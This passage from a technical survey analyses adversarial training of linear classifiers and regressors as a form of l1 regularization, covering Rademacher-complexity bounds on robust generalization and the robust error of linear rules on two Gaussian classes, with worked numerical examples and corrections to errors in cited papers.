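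For two losses, the ℓ1 norm becomes a separate penalty term. The linear loss has a constant slope, so its worst case is exactly −m + ε‖w‖₁, which is ℓ1 regularization with λ = ε. With the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, used in boosting, the reduction in margin multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, e^(ε‖w‖₁). Taking the logarithm of the average loss gives ln((1/n) Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ)) + ε‖w‖₁, which is minimized by the same w. The logistic loss can't be separated this way, and Feng and Paudice still write the norm inside the logarithm in their 2026 analysis.

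### One budget for the whole training set

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor found a different route to an exact equivalence in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, which appeared as a journal article in 2009. They kept the hinge loss and changed the adversary. Each example no longer has its own limit. Instead, the adversary has a total c to divide among the n training examples:

‖δ₁‖∞ + … + ‖δₙ‖∞ ≤ c.

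If no plane separates the two classes in the training data, the worst total hinge loss is

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖₁.

The proof has two steps. First, moving example i by ‖δᵢ‖∞ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖δᵢ‖∞‖w‖₁, so the total cannot rise by more than c‖w‖₁. Second, since the data are not separable, every classifier misclassifies at least one example. That example is already on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so applying the whole perturbation budget to it in the worst-case direction raises the total by exactly c‖w‖₁.

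The theorem also covers other ways of dividing the budget among examples, provided that the adversary can use all of it on any one example and that splitting it never allows more total movement. If the budget limits Euclidean lengths instead, the penalty becomes c‖w‖₂. The usual support vector machine penalizes the square of this norm, which gives the same classifiers after a change of coefficient.

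For separable data, the penalized objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case hinge loss. Take two examples with margins of 3 and 6, and again let ‖w‖₁ = 3.5. A shared budget of 0.2 can lower one of the margins by 0.7, which leaves both hinge losses at zero, but the penalized objective is 0.7. Xu and colleagues note that with some popular kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel, the transformed data are always separable.

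With separate budgets the equivalence generally fails even for data that are not separable. The four margins in the table show the difference.

| Adversary | Worst total hinge loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Shared budget of 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Separate budget of 0.2 for each example | 3.4 |
| Shared budget of 0.8 | 4.8 |

The last two adversaries have the same total budget, but the one with separate budgets wastes half of it on examples whose hinge loss stays at zero, while the one with a shared budget uses all of it on the misclassified example. An ℓ1 penalty of ε on the average loss corresponds to a shared budget of nε. For 50,000 images and a budget of 8/255, that adversary could move every pixel of a single image by more than 1,500 times its full range. This makes little sense as a model of an attack, and it explains why the penalty is so pessimistic when λ = ε.

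Xu and colleagues call separate budgets pessimistic. To cover every perturbation their shared budget allows, separate budgets must give each example the full c, which can raise the penalty's coefficient to nc. They compare adversaries with the same largest movement per example, whereas the table's last two rows hold the total fixed. The fair comparison depends on the threat. Measurement noise rarely pushes all examples in the most harmful direction at once, but an attacker at test time can perturb every input separately.

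The paper also argues that robustness explains why support vector machines do well on new data. Its proof treats the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set and pairs test examples with training examples of the same class that are at most c away. The share of unpaired test examples goes to zero as the sample grows. The proof forms these pairs by dividing the space into cells of side c/√d. A ten-dimensional unit cube with c = 0.1 has 10¹⁵ such cells for each class, so the result holds in the limit but gives little assurance at realistic sample sizes.

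### Threes, sevens and weight decay

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) brought the comparison with ℓ1 regularization to the study of neural networks. At the time, many researchers blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions was enough to cause them, and used logistic regression as their simplest case.

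They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten threes from sevens in MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of clean images. The worst perturbation with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. They considered this budget fair because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or background, and people can still read the perturbed digits.

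The number of pixels accounts for much of the damage. At this budget, the attack lowers the margin by 0.25 × 784 = 196 times the average absolute weight. If all weights were equally large, random noise of ±0.25 per pixel would typically change the margin by only 7 times that weight, because most of the changes cancel. Accordingly, training a neural network on random noise gave almost no protection in the paper's experiments. Under the single-step attack, the ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of test images and the two noise-trained networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, while a network trained on the attack itself misclassified only 17.9%.

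The paper's formula for adversarial logistic regression minimizes the average of ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). This is wrong for negative examples because the label y multiplies the penalty as well as the score, so the adversary would raise the margin. The correct expression is ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)). For a negative example with a score margin of 1 and ε‖w‖₁ = 0.7, the printed formula gives a loss of 0.168 instead of 0.554. The surrounding discussion does not depend on this error.

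Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that ℓ1 weight decay, their name for the ℓ1 penalty, overestimates what an adversary can do. The penalty remains even when the margins are large, whereas the adversarial term can shrink toward zero. They add that the adversarial term may not shrink if the model is too simple to fit the data, because its margins stay small, and adversarial training then makes the fit worse.

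The overestimate grows with several classes, because the adversary must use one perturbation against all the weight vectors at once. If the true class has weights (3, 3) and a rival has (3, 2), the adversary can reduce the lead between them by only ε‖(0, 1)‖₁ = ε. Separate ℓ1 penalties on the two weight vectors would add up to ε(6 + 5) = 11ε.

Their experimental evidence comes from a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training on MNIST worked well with ε = 0.25. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, which left the training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. A first-layer penalty adds up the weights of all the hidden units, so its suitable coefficient also depends on their number, and the hundredfold difference therefore does not measure the effect of moving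 the penalty outside the loss.

### When the loss is squared

Linear regression predicts a number y instead of a class, and the usual loss is the square of the residual r = y − w·x. The adversary can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction and moves it further from y. The worst loss is therefore

(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)².

The formula also covers the squared loss (1 − m)² in classification, which the closed form for margin losses does not. At a margin of 1.5 with ε‖w‖₁ = 0.7, the adversary raises the margin to 2.2, for a loss of 1.44, because lowering it to 0.8 would give a loss of only 0.04.

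Expanding the square and averaging over the training set gives

mean of r² + 2ε‖w‖₁ × mean of |r| + ε²‖w‖₁².

The middle term resembles the Lasso penalty, but its coefficient is proportional to the average absolute residual, so it is large when the data are noisy and zero when the model fits perfectly. The last term remains even then, so the adversary's penalty never fades to zero under the squared loss, as it can under the logistic loss.

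In 2023, Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out how closely the solutions follow the Lasso. Like the Lasso, ℓ∞ training yields sparse weights. All of them are zero exactly when

ε ≥ maxⱼ |Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ| / Σᵢ |yᵢ|.

Doubling every y leaves this threshold unchanged, while the corresponding threshold for λ in the Lasso doubles.

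On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the two methods traced almost identical paths as the penalty varied. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the solutions coincide if the outputs are positive, every feature averages zero and the weights are small enough. All the residuals are then positive, so their average absolute value equals the average output, and the coefficient of ‖w‖₁ in the middle term no longer depends on the weights. These conditions are odd for a regression, because without an intercept the predictions average zero while the outputs are all positive. Ribeiro and colleagues also show that a similar equivalence holds approximately for features distributed symmetrically around zero.

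#### A perfect fit at a positive budget

Adversarial training and the Lasso behave differently when there are more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly, and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. The Lasso approaches such a solution only as λ goes to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training reaches it at every positive budget up to a threshold, if the examples are linearly independent.

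One example with one feature, x = 1 and y = 1, shows the mechanism. The adversarial loss is (|1 − w| + ε|w|)², which is smallest at w = 1, a perfect fit, for any budget ε below 1, and at w = 0 for any budget above 1. The Lasso minimizes (1 − w)² + λ|w|, which gives w = 1 − λ/2 for λ below 2, so any positive λ pulls the weight away from the perfect fit. The difference comes from the kink in |r|, where r = 1 − w is the residual. This kink can set residuals to exactly zero, as the kink in |wⱼ| does with weights.

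In general, the threshold is 1/(n‖α‖∞), where α maximizes α·y subject to |Σᵢ αᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every feature j. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error fell abruptly at this threshold. With the number of examples fixed at 60, the threshold rose as the number of features grew.

A small budget can thus make the learner fit the noise in its training data perfectly. Whether this hurts depends on the data. On the wheat genomes, with 1,000 features, tuned adversarial training and the tuned Lasso clearly outperformed the minimum-norm interpolator, but the three methods performed similarly with many more features.

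### The square-root Lasso

To tune the Lasso with a guarantee, one has to know how noisy the outputs are. The square-root Lasso avoids this by penalizing the square root of the mean squared error:

√(mean of r²) + λ‖w‖₁.

Squaring this objective does not move its minimum, and with λ = ε it gives

mean of r² + 2ε‖w‖₁ × √(mean of r²) + ε²‖w‖₁².

This differs from adversarial training only in the middle term, which uses the root mean square of the residuals instead of their average absolute value. For normally distributed residuals, the average absolute value is about 80% of the root mean square, so the square-root Lasso penalizes somewhat more.

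The reason is again how the adversary divides the budget. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, join the two methods in one family. The adversary gives example i a budget of its own, tᵢ, subject to

((1/n) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

As p goes to infinity, the condition becomes tᵢ ≤ ε for every example, which gives ordinary adversarial training. With p = 2, the condition limits only the root mean square of the budgets. The adversary then makes each tᵢ proportional to the residual, and the result is the square-root Lasso.

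With four residuals of 0, 0, 0 and 2, ‖w‖₁ = 1 and ε = 0.2, a separate budget for each example gives an average worst-case loss of 1.24. With p = 2, the adversary uses the whole shared budget on the last example, which moves its prediction by 0.4 and raises the average to 1.44. Below p = 2 the worst case is infinite, because this adversary can also move a tiny fraction of the data very far, and the squared loss grows faster with distance than the budget used.

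Ribeiro and colleagues connected the methods in 2023 through the matrix of perturbations, which has one row per example and one column per feature. Limiting each row gives adversarial training, and limiting the Euclidean length of each column gives the square-root Lasso. For the second result, they set λ equal to the column limit, but under their definition of the square-root Lasso it should be the limit divided by √n. They also say their classification formula generalizes Xu and colleagues' theorem. The formula covers more losses, but only with separate budgets, so it does not include the shared-budget result.

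#### Choosing a budget without knowing the noise

Suppose the outputs follow yᵢ = w*·xᵢ + eᵢ, where w* is the true weight vector and eᵢ is noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if ε exceeds 3 maxⱼ |Σᵢ xᵢⱼeᵢ| / Σᵢ |eᵢ|, the average squared difference between the learned and the true predictions on the training inputs is at most

8ε‖w*‖₁ × (mean of |e| + 10ε‖w*‖₁).

Doubling the noise doubles both the fraction's numerator and its denominator, so the required budget stays the same. For normally distributed noise and features no larger than M, a budget proportional to M√(ln d / n) is enough with high probability. The error bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for the Lasso when the noise level is known.

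The budget in this result is a tuning parameter that shrinks tenfold when the number of examples grows a hundredfold, whereas an attacker's budget does not shrink as the defender collects data. The theorem therefore supports adversarial training as a way to fit clean data, but does not show that training with this budget protects against a fixed attack.

Stefansson and colleagues extend the guarantee to every p from 2 upwards. If the true weights are sparse and the features are not too strongly correlated, the bound improves from 1/√n to 1/n. Their simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ followed these rates, and p made little difference to the error. The choice of p, which sets how the adversary divides its budget, matters more for whether the model fits its training data perfectly. The threshold for this interpolation is typically higher for p = 2 than for larger values, which all share the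 same threshold.

### Solving the problem faster

The solver that needed less than five minutes for the wheat genomes comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' 2025 conference paper on optimization. It treats classification and regression differently.

For classification, the difficulty is that ‖w‖₁ has kinks. The method replaces ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss with a new variable t and requires t ≥ ε‖w‖₁, which makes the objective smooth when the loss is logistic. The paper also rescales t to make the steps better behaved. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves (w, t) to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. This reduces the absolute value of every weight by the same amount, stopping at zero, and raises t. Finding that amount takes little more than sorting the weights.

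Smoothness reduces the number of steps needed. After k steps, the bound on the error is proportional to 1/√k for plain gradient descent on the original objective, 1/k for the new method and 1/k² for its accelerated version. Cutting the bound by a factor of 100 therefore takes 10,000, 100 and 10 times as many steps, respectively.

For regression, the algorithm uses the identity

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η),

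which holds for positive a and b, with the minimum at η = a/(a + b). With a = 3 and b = 1, the best η is 0.75, and the two terms are 12 and 4, which add up to 16. Applied to the residual and to each weight separately, the identity turns the adversarial loss into

r²/η₀ + ε² Σⱼ wⱼ²/ηⱼ,

where the shares η₀, …, η_d are positive and sum to 1. For fixed shares, this is a weighted ridge regression, a least-squares problem with a penalty on squared weights, which has an explicit solution. The algorithm alternates between solving it and updating the shares. Examples with small residuals gain influence and small weights incur larger penalties, which drives both towards zero. A tiny constant prevents division by zero.

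The paper prints ε where this formula has ε². Training with the printed version would use a budget of √ε, which is 0.1 when the user asks for 0.01. A later paper by the same group correctly prints ε².

The reported running times, in seconds, compare the regression solver with the modelling package CVXPY, run with both its default solver and the commercial solver MOSEK.

| Parameters | CVXPY, default | CVXPY with MOSEK | Specialized solver |
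|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

The speed advantage over MOSEK is a factor of about five at 1,000 parameters and 2.4 at 30,000. The comparison of minutes with a day on the full wheat data is against the default solver.

Ribeiro and colleagues also use the theory of noise to set a default budget. They draw random outputs from a normal distribution, compute the threshold at which all weights become zero, and take its 95th percentile over many draws. If the real outputs are pure noise of this kind, the method sets all weights to zero about 95% of the time. The default omits the theorem's factor of 3 because they found it worked better without it, so the error bound does not strictly cover the default.

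On the wheat data, the default explained 35% of the variance in the test outputs, compared with 38% for a Lasso tuned by cross-validation, which tries many values of λ on held-out data. On seven other datasets, the default matched the tuned Lasso or trailed it by up to five percentage points. Under attack with a budget of 0.2, it beat the Lasso on all seven. In predicting the age of abalone, it still explained 18% of the variance, while the Lasso did worse than a constant prediction.

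### Kernels, components and networks

The later paper with the correct square is *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025). Input perturbations have no simple worst case under a kernel, so the adversary in this paper perturbs the transformed features instead. For a function f, the worst squared loss is then (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ measures the size of f in the transformed space. This is an upper bound on the worst squared loss under a corresponding set of input perturbations. Kernel ridge regression adds a multiple of ‖f‖² outside the square, and the best multiple depends on the noise. With the norm inside the square, a default ε often performed about as well as ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

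*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) reuses the reweighted ridge solver for a task other than prediction. Principal component analysis summarizes many features by a few weighted sums, and in the sparse version each sum involves only a few features. One step of the new method solves a separate adversarial regression for each component.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (October 2026) finds an ℓ1 penalty for neural networks in the large-sample limit. Its training objective combines an adversarial term with weight decay. As the sample grows, the trained networks approach a classifier that is optimal on clean data and, among all such classifiers, minimizes a penalty. For a linear classifier and an ℓ∞ budget, this penalty is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, where α is a constant. For a network, the ℓ1 norm of the score's gradient,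 averaged over the data, replaces ‖w‖₁. This favours networks whose score at a typical input responds to only a few features.

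## Why the size of the weights must be bounded, and in which norm, 2018 to 2020

An ℓ1 penalty discourages large weights, whereas a norm constraint limits the learner to weight vectors with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W. So far only the linear loss has required such a limit, but the standard guarantees about new data require one for every loss. The choice of norm also matters, because a bound on some norms still allows the adversary's reduction of the margin, ε‖w‖₁, to grow with the number of features.

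### What rescaling changes

Multiplying w and b by a positive number c leaves the robust error and the ℓ∞ margins unchanged, but it multiplies every robust margin by c and so changes the losses. For instance, robust margins of 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.3c and −0.1c.

| c | Robust error | Average hinge loss | Average logistic loss | Average linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.99 | 0.688 | −0.01 |
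| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.649 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.681 | −1 |
| 100 | 50% | 5.50 | 5.00 | −10 |

The hinge and logistic losses have a best scale here, because larger weights increase the loss from the one mistake. The linear loss keeps falling as the weights grow until they reach the boundary set by a norm constraint, and the shape of the allowed region helps determine which weights the learner picks. The value of W hardly matters in this case because, without an intercept, doubling W only doubles the best weights.

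For the hinge and logistic losses, the main reason to bound the weights is to limit the generalization gap, the difference between the average loss on new data and on the training set. Larger weights magnify the effect of chance differences between the two, so a guarantee on the gap that covers every classifier the learner might choose requires a bound on the weights.

### The dimension factor

A limit on ‖w‖ₚ also limits ‖w‖₁. Hölder's inequality extends the earlier bound for the ℓ₂ norm to every p:

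‖w‖₁ ≤ d^(1−1/p) ‖w‖ₚ.

Weights of equal size again reach the bound, so the largest reduction in margin under the constraint is εW d^(1−1/p). For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with W = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 when the ℓ1 norm of the weights is bounded, 2.8 for the ℓ2 norm and 78.4 for the ℓ∞ norm.

| Constraint | Weights that lose the most margin | Largest ε‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | any whose absolute values add up to 1 | 0.1 |
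| ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | all equal to ±1/28 | 2.8 |
| ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1 | all equal to ±1 | 78.4 |

If every feature lies between −1 and 1, the highest possible clean scores under the three constraints are 1, 28 and 784, so the adversary can remove up to a tenth of the maximum in each case. The dimension factor is harmful when the inputs do not grow with d. For example, if every image has an ℓ₂ length of 1, no clean score exceeds 1 under the ℓ₂ constraint, but the adversary can still remove up to 2.8.

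### How well a class of classifiers fits coin flips

In 2018, robust neural networks had a much wider generalization gap than ordinary ones. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a CIFAR-10 network that, under attack, correctly classified about 96% of its training images but only 47% of the test images. Better training methods later brought these figures to around 80% and 60%, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation of the gap in the simplest case, the linear classifier.

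Their tool, Rademacher complexity, measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each training example and write the result as σᵢ = +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class whose values agree best with the tosses, and average its agreement over all possible tosses:

ℜ(F) = (1/n) E[max over f in F of Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)].

Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 for all 100 examples, and |w| ≤ W. The best weight is W or −W, whichever matches the majority of the tosses. In 100 tosses, the majority exceeds the minority by about 8 on average, so the complexity is about 0.08W. With 10,000 examples it is 0.008W. The complexity is proportional to W, so it would be infinite without a limit on the weight.

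If the loss always lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − η, every classifier in the class satisfies

risk on new data ≤ risk on training data + 2ℜ(losses) + 3B√(ln(2/η)/(2n)).

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains why random signs appear in a statement about new data. The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second sample from the same source. Swapping an example with its counterpart doesn't change the distribution, so each difference between the two can be given a random sign. Yin and colleagues write 2B where the formula has 2, but the two are the same when B = 1.

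If the slope of a margin loss never exceeds L, the complexity of the losses is at most L times that of the margins, so it is enough to study the margins.

### What an ℓ∞ adversary adds

With an adversary, the relevant values are the robust margins, and their weighted sum splits into two parts:

Σᵢ σᵢ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁) = w·(Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ Σᵢ σᵢ.

The first part gives the clean complexity ℜ. The second contains no data, only the imbalance of the coins. If −1 comes up more often than +1, this part is positive and grows with ‖w‖₁. Otherwise, the best it can be is zero, at w = 0. The imbalance averages at most √n in absolute value, and only half of the cases count. Dividing by n and inserting the largest possible ε‖w‖₁ gives an extra term of at most

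εW d^(1−1/p) / (2√n).

The dimension factor thus comes entirely from the dense weight vectors that the constraint allows. Under an ℓ1 constraint, ‖w‖₁ cannot exceed W however many features there are, so the factor is 1.

Yin and colleagues prove an upper bound without the 2 in the denominator. They also prove a matching lower bound, which states that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as both ℜ and cεW d^(1−1/p)/√n, where c is a fixed constant between 0 and 1. The adversarial complexity must therefore depend on dimension for every p above 1.

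Their proof of the lower bound contains a gap. It treats

W‖u − v sign(u)‖_q, with u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ, v = ε Σᵢ σᵢ and 1/p + 1/q = 1,

as the exact maximum over w. If v exceeds |uⱼ| for some feature, the best choice is wⱼ = 0, but the expression counts a positive contribution of v − |uⱼ|. It is then only an upper bound on the maximum, which cannot support a lower bound on the complexity.

The theorem still holds because Awasthi and colleagues prove it another way. A set of tosses is as likely as the same set with every toss reversed, so changing the sign of v does not change the average maximum. Averaging the two versions cancels the norm term and leaves at least the clean complexity. A similar average cancels the data term and leaves the adversary's term. This gives c = 1/(2√2), or about 0.35, while the constant in their upper bound is 1/2.

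Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and each of the 784 features has a root mean square of 0.3. With W = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bounds are as follows.

| Constraint | Clean complexity, at most | Adversary's extra term, at most |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | 0.036 | 0.0016 |
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | 0.27 | 0.044 |
| ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1 | 7.4 | 1.24 |

Under the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ constraints, the adversary adds about a sixth to the clean bound. That share would be the same with a million features, because the clean bound and the adversary's extra term grow at the same rate when the size of each feature is fixed. Under the ℓ₁ constraint, the clean bound grows only as √(ln d), where d is the number of features, and the extra term does not grow.

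Switching to an ℓ₁ constraint helps only for some tasks, depending on the classifier they need. If a single feature with means ±1 is enough, the weight vector (1, 0, …, 0) has an average score margin of 1, and its ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms are both 1. With 400 features, an ℓ₂ limit of 1 allows ℓ₁ norms of up to 20, so an ℓ₁ limit of 1 makes the largest possible adversary's term 20 times smaller. If the signal is instead spread over 400 weak features with means ±0.1, as in the earlier example, equal weights of 0.025 give the same average margin, with an ℓ₂ norm of 0.5 and an ℓ₁ norm of 10. An ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 already keeps the ℓ₁ norm at or below 10, so adding an ℓ₁ limit of 10 has no effect. A tighter ℓ₁ limit would exclude this classifier and raise the training loss.

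### Two experiments on MNIST

Yin and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits, using a linear classifier with ten classes and cross-entropy loss. They trained each classifier on only 1,000 images to make the gap easy to see, and repeated each setting ten times with a fresh random sample.

In the first experiment, they added λ‖W‖₁ to the worst-case loss, where W here is the matrix of all the weights. The gap shrank as λ increased, which agrees with the theory. But a smaller gap need not mean better performance on new images, since a penalty large enough to set every weight to zero would remove the gap and leave a useless classifier.

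The second experiment used no penalty and varied the number of pixels. Yin and colleagues increased it from 784 to 3,136 by replacing each pixel of brightness a with a two-by-two patch of pixels of brightness a/2. They reduced it to 196 by replacing each two-by-two patch of the original image with one pixel, whose brightness was the square root of the sum of the four squared brightnesses. Both steps preserve the ℓ₂ length of every image. The gap was wider with more pixels, which they take as confirmation of the dimension factor.

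For a linear classifier, however, training on images enlarged this way with budget ε is equivalent to training on the originals with budget 2ε. Suppose all four copies of a pixel have weight u. Together they contribute 4u × a/2 = 2ua to the score, and the adversary can change that by 4|u|ε. In the original image, one pixel with weight 2u contributes the same amount, but the adversary can change it by only 2|u|ε. Unequal weights on the four copies cannot reduce the adversary's effect. Shrinking the images roughly halves the budget, apart from the lost detail.

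The result is consistent with the bound, where ε and √d appear only as a product under an ℓ₂ constraint. It is evidence that the gap grows with the perturbation budget relative to pixel brightness, but it does not isolate an effect of having more features.

The paper also extends the theory to multiple classes and neural networks. With K classes, its upper bound has the same dimension factor, and the adversary's term grows with K^(3/2). For neural networks, it proves that the adversarial complexity grows at least as fast as √d if only the product of the layers' spectral norms, which measure how far each layer can stretch a vector, is bounded. In a test on a four-layer network, an ℓ1 penalty again narrowed the gap under projected gradient descent.

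### Separate limits and other adversaries

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, reached a similar bound at the same time but read it more optimistically. They limit two norms of the weights separately, ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂ and, for an ℓ∞ adversary, ‖w‖₁ ≤ M₁. If no input is longer than R, the adversarial complexity is at most

M₂R/√n + εM₁/(2√n).

The formula contains no power of d, and Khim and Loh conclude that adversarial perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization. Yin and colleagues took nearly the same formula as a reason why robust generalization is hard. The conclusions differ because they depend on what one assumes about M₁. If we know only that ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂, then M₁ can be as large as √d M₂, which brings back a factor of √d. In the example with 1,000 images, also keeping ‖w‖₁ below 5 lowers the adversary's term from 0.044 to 0.008.

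Khim and Loh include an intercept b in their classifiers, but the bound has no term for it. If |b| can be as large as b₀, the bound must include an extra term of at most b₀/√n, which the adversary does not affect.

They derive a second guarantee, for the hinge loss, that replaces the worst-case training loss with the clean loss plus ε‖w‖₁ times the share of training examples whose robust margin is below 1. This share is zero when every training example has a robust margin of at least 1. The bound is therefore tighter than one with a fixed ℓ1 penalty with coefficient ε, though no tighter than the worst-case loss itself.

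Awasthi and colleagues extend the analysis to an adversary who must keep ‖δ‖ᵣ ≤ ε for any r of at least 1. The dimension factor becomes the larger of 1 and d^(1−1/r−1/p). For d = 784, it takes these values:

| Adversary's limit | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | ‖w‖∞ ≤ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 28 | 784 |
| ℓ₂ | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| ℓ₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The factor disappears when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, so Awasthi and colleagues recommend constraining the weights in the dual of the adversary's norm, or in an ℓp norm with a smaller p. An ℓ1 constraint removes the factor for every adversary in the table, but it is necessary only for an ℓ∞ adversary.

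Their paper also tightens the bound on the clean complexity for p between 1 and 2. The improvement is largest when different examples use different features. If each of 784 examples has a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 and shared with no other example, the earlier bound for p = 1.25 is about ten times the new one.

### A bound on the gap is not the gap

These theorems bound the gap between training and test performance for every classifier in the class. The classifier that training picks may not be the one with the largest gap, and the bound may be too loose to be useful. With the 1,000 examples above, the ℓ₂ constraint, and a loss between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, the robust risk on new data exceeds the training risk by at most 0.75, with 95% confidence. The adversary accounts for only 0.09 of this. A guarantee this loose is of little use because random guessing is already right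 half the time.

The lower bound also does not prove that the adversary widens the gap, because it bounds only the complexity. For the linear loss, the worst case is −y w·x + ε‖w‖₁. The second term is the same on the training set and on new data, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, and the gap for any fixed classifier is the same with and without the adversary. Yet under the ℓ∞ constraint in the example, the complexity bound rises by up to 1.24.

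Yin and colleagues justify using the lower bound by noting that Rademacher complexity also bounds the largest gap in the class from below. This bound holds only up to a correction of the order of the largest average loss divided by √n. The adversary's extra term is of the same order, so the correction can cancel it completely.

With other losses, the gap itself can grow. Suppose all score margins lie between 2 and 4 and the adversary reduces each by 2. The clean hinge loss is zero for every example, so there is no gap. The robust margins lie between 0 and 2, where the hinge loss varies, so its training average can differ from its average on new data. The size of this difference depends on the data and the classifier, and the complexity bounds do not determine it.

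### Newer bounds, from 2026

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, recovers the dimension factors of both Yin and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues from one general inequality. Chu then proposes a different measure, the most that the average loss of any classifier in the class could rise if the data moved by a given distance. For linear scores, this is the distance times the largest dual norm of the weights. Subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from every margin does not affect how fast the score changes with the data, so the adversary adds nothing to this measure. Chu concludes that attacks on linear models shift the losses without making the class more complex, which agrees with the cancellation under the linear loss.

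The guarantee from the new measure converges much more slowly. It depends on the distance between the training data and the true distribution. With n examples and d features, that distance shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d) when d is large. With 784 features, a billion examples reduce this factor from 1 to 0.97. The largest dual norm also contains the dimension factor if the constraint is on another norm.

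Other recent work counts errors instead of measuring losses, so the scale of the weights does not matter. It relies on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, which is d + 1 for linear classifiers with an intercept. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, for any set of allowed perturbations, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning if the guarantee must hold for every data distribution.

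*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) achieves a sample size proportional to the VC dimension divided by the permitted error. The previous best bound, from 2025, also contained the product of the VC dimension and the number of features, which is roughly d² for linear classifiers. The new method trains and combines several robust classifiers, so its final rule need not be linear even if each classifier is.

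Yin and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that an adversary does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers. They argue that this result cannot explain why robust generalization is hard in practice, and that norm-based bounds are often tighter. The two kinds of bound are compatible. A guarantee for all distributions requires a number of examples proportional to d, with or without an adversary. Norm-based bounds can give stronger guarantees when there are far fewer examples than features, but in that case the adversary's factor d^(1−1/p) can make them too loose to be useful.

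## The budget as a loss of signal: two Gaussian classes, 2018 to 2021

The bounds on the generalization gap hold for any data. If the data follow the two-Gaussian model, one can instead calculate the robust error of a linear rule exactly and find the rule that minimizes it.

### The robust error of a linear rule

Consider a rule that predicts the sign of w·x, without an intercept. In the two-Gaussian model, the score margin y w·x has the same normal distribution for both classes. Its mean is w·μ and its standard deviation is ‖w‖_Σ = √(wᵀΣw). The adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every margin, and the rule fails when the remainder is not positive. Hence

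robust error = Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖_Σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This formula appears in the appendix of Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Dan and colleagues build their analysis on it.

The adversary lowers the numerator without changing the denominator. Every example of a class moves by the same vector, so the class's distribution shifts towards the boundary but keeps its shape. The budget therefore reduces the signal without adding noise. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean error.

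If the classes are equally frequent and the numerator is positive, an intercept can't help, because it moves the boundary towards one class and adds more errors there than it removes in the other. If the numerator is negative, the rule misclassifies more than half the examples under attack, so always predicting the same class does better.

### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

The best rule maximizes the fraction (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖_Σ. Since rescaling w does not change this fraction, we can require ‖w‖_Σ ≤ 1 and maximize the numerator. The term ε‖w‖₁ is the largest value of w·z over all vectors z in the adversary's box, so the problem becomes

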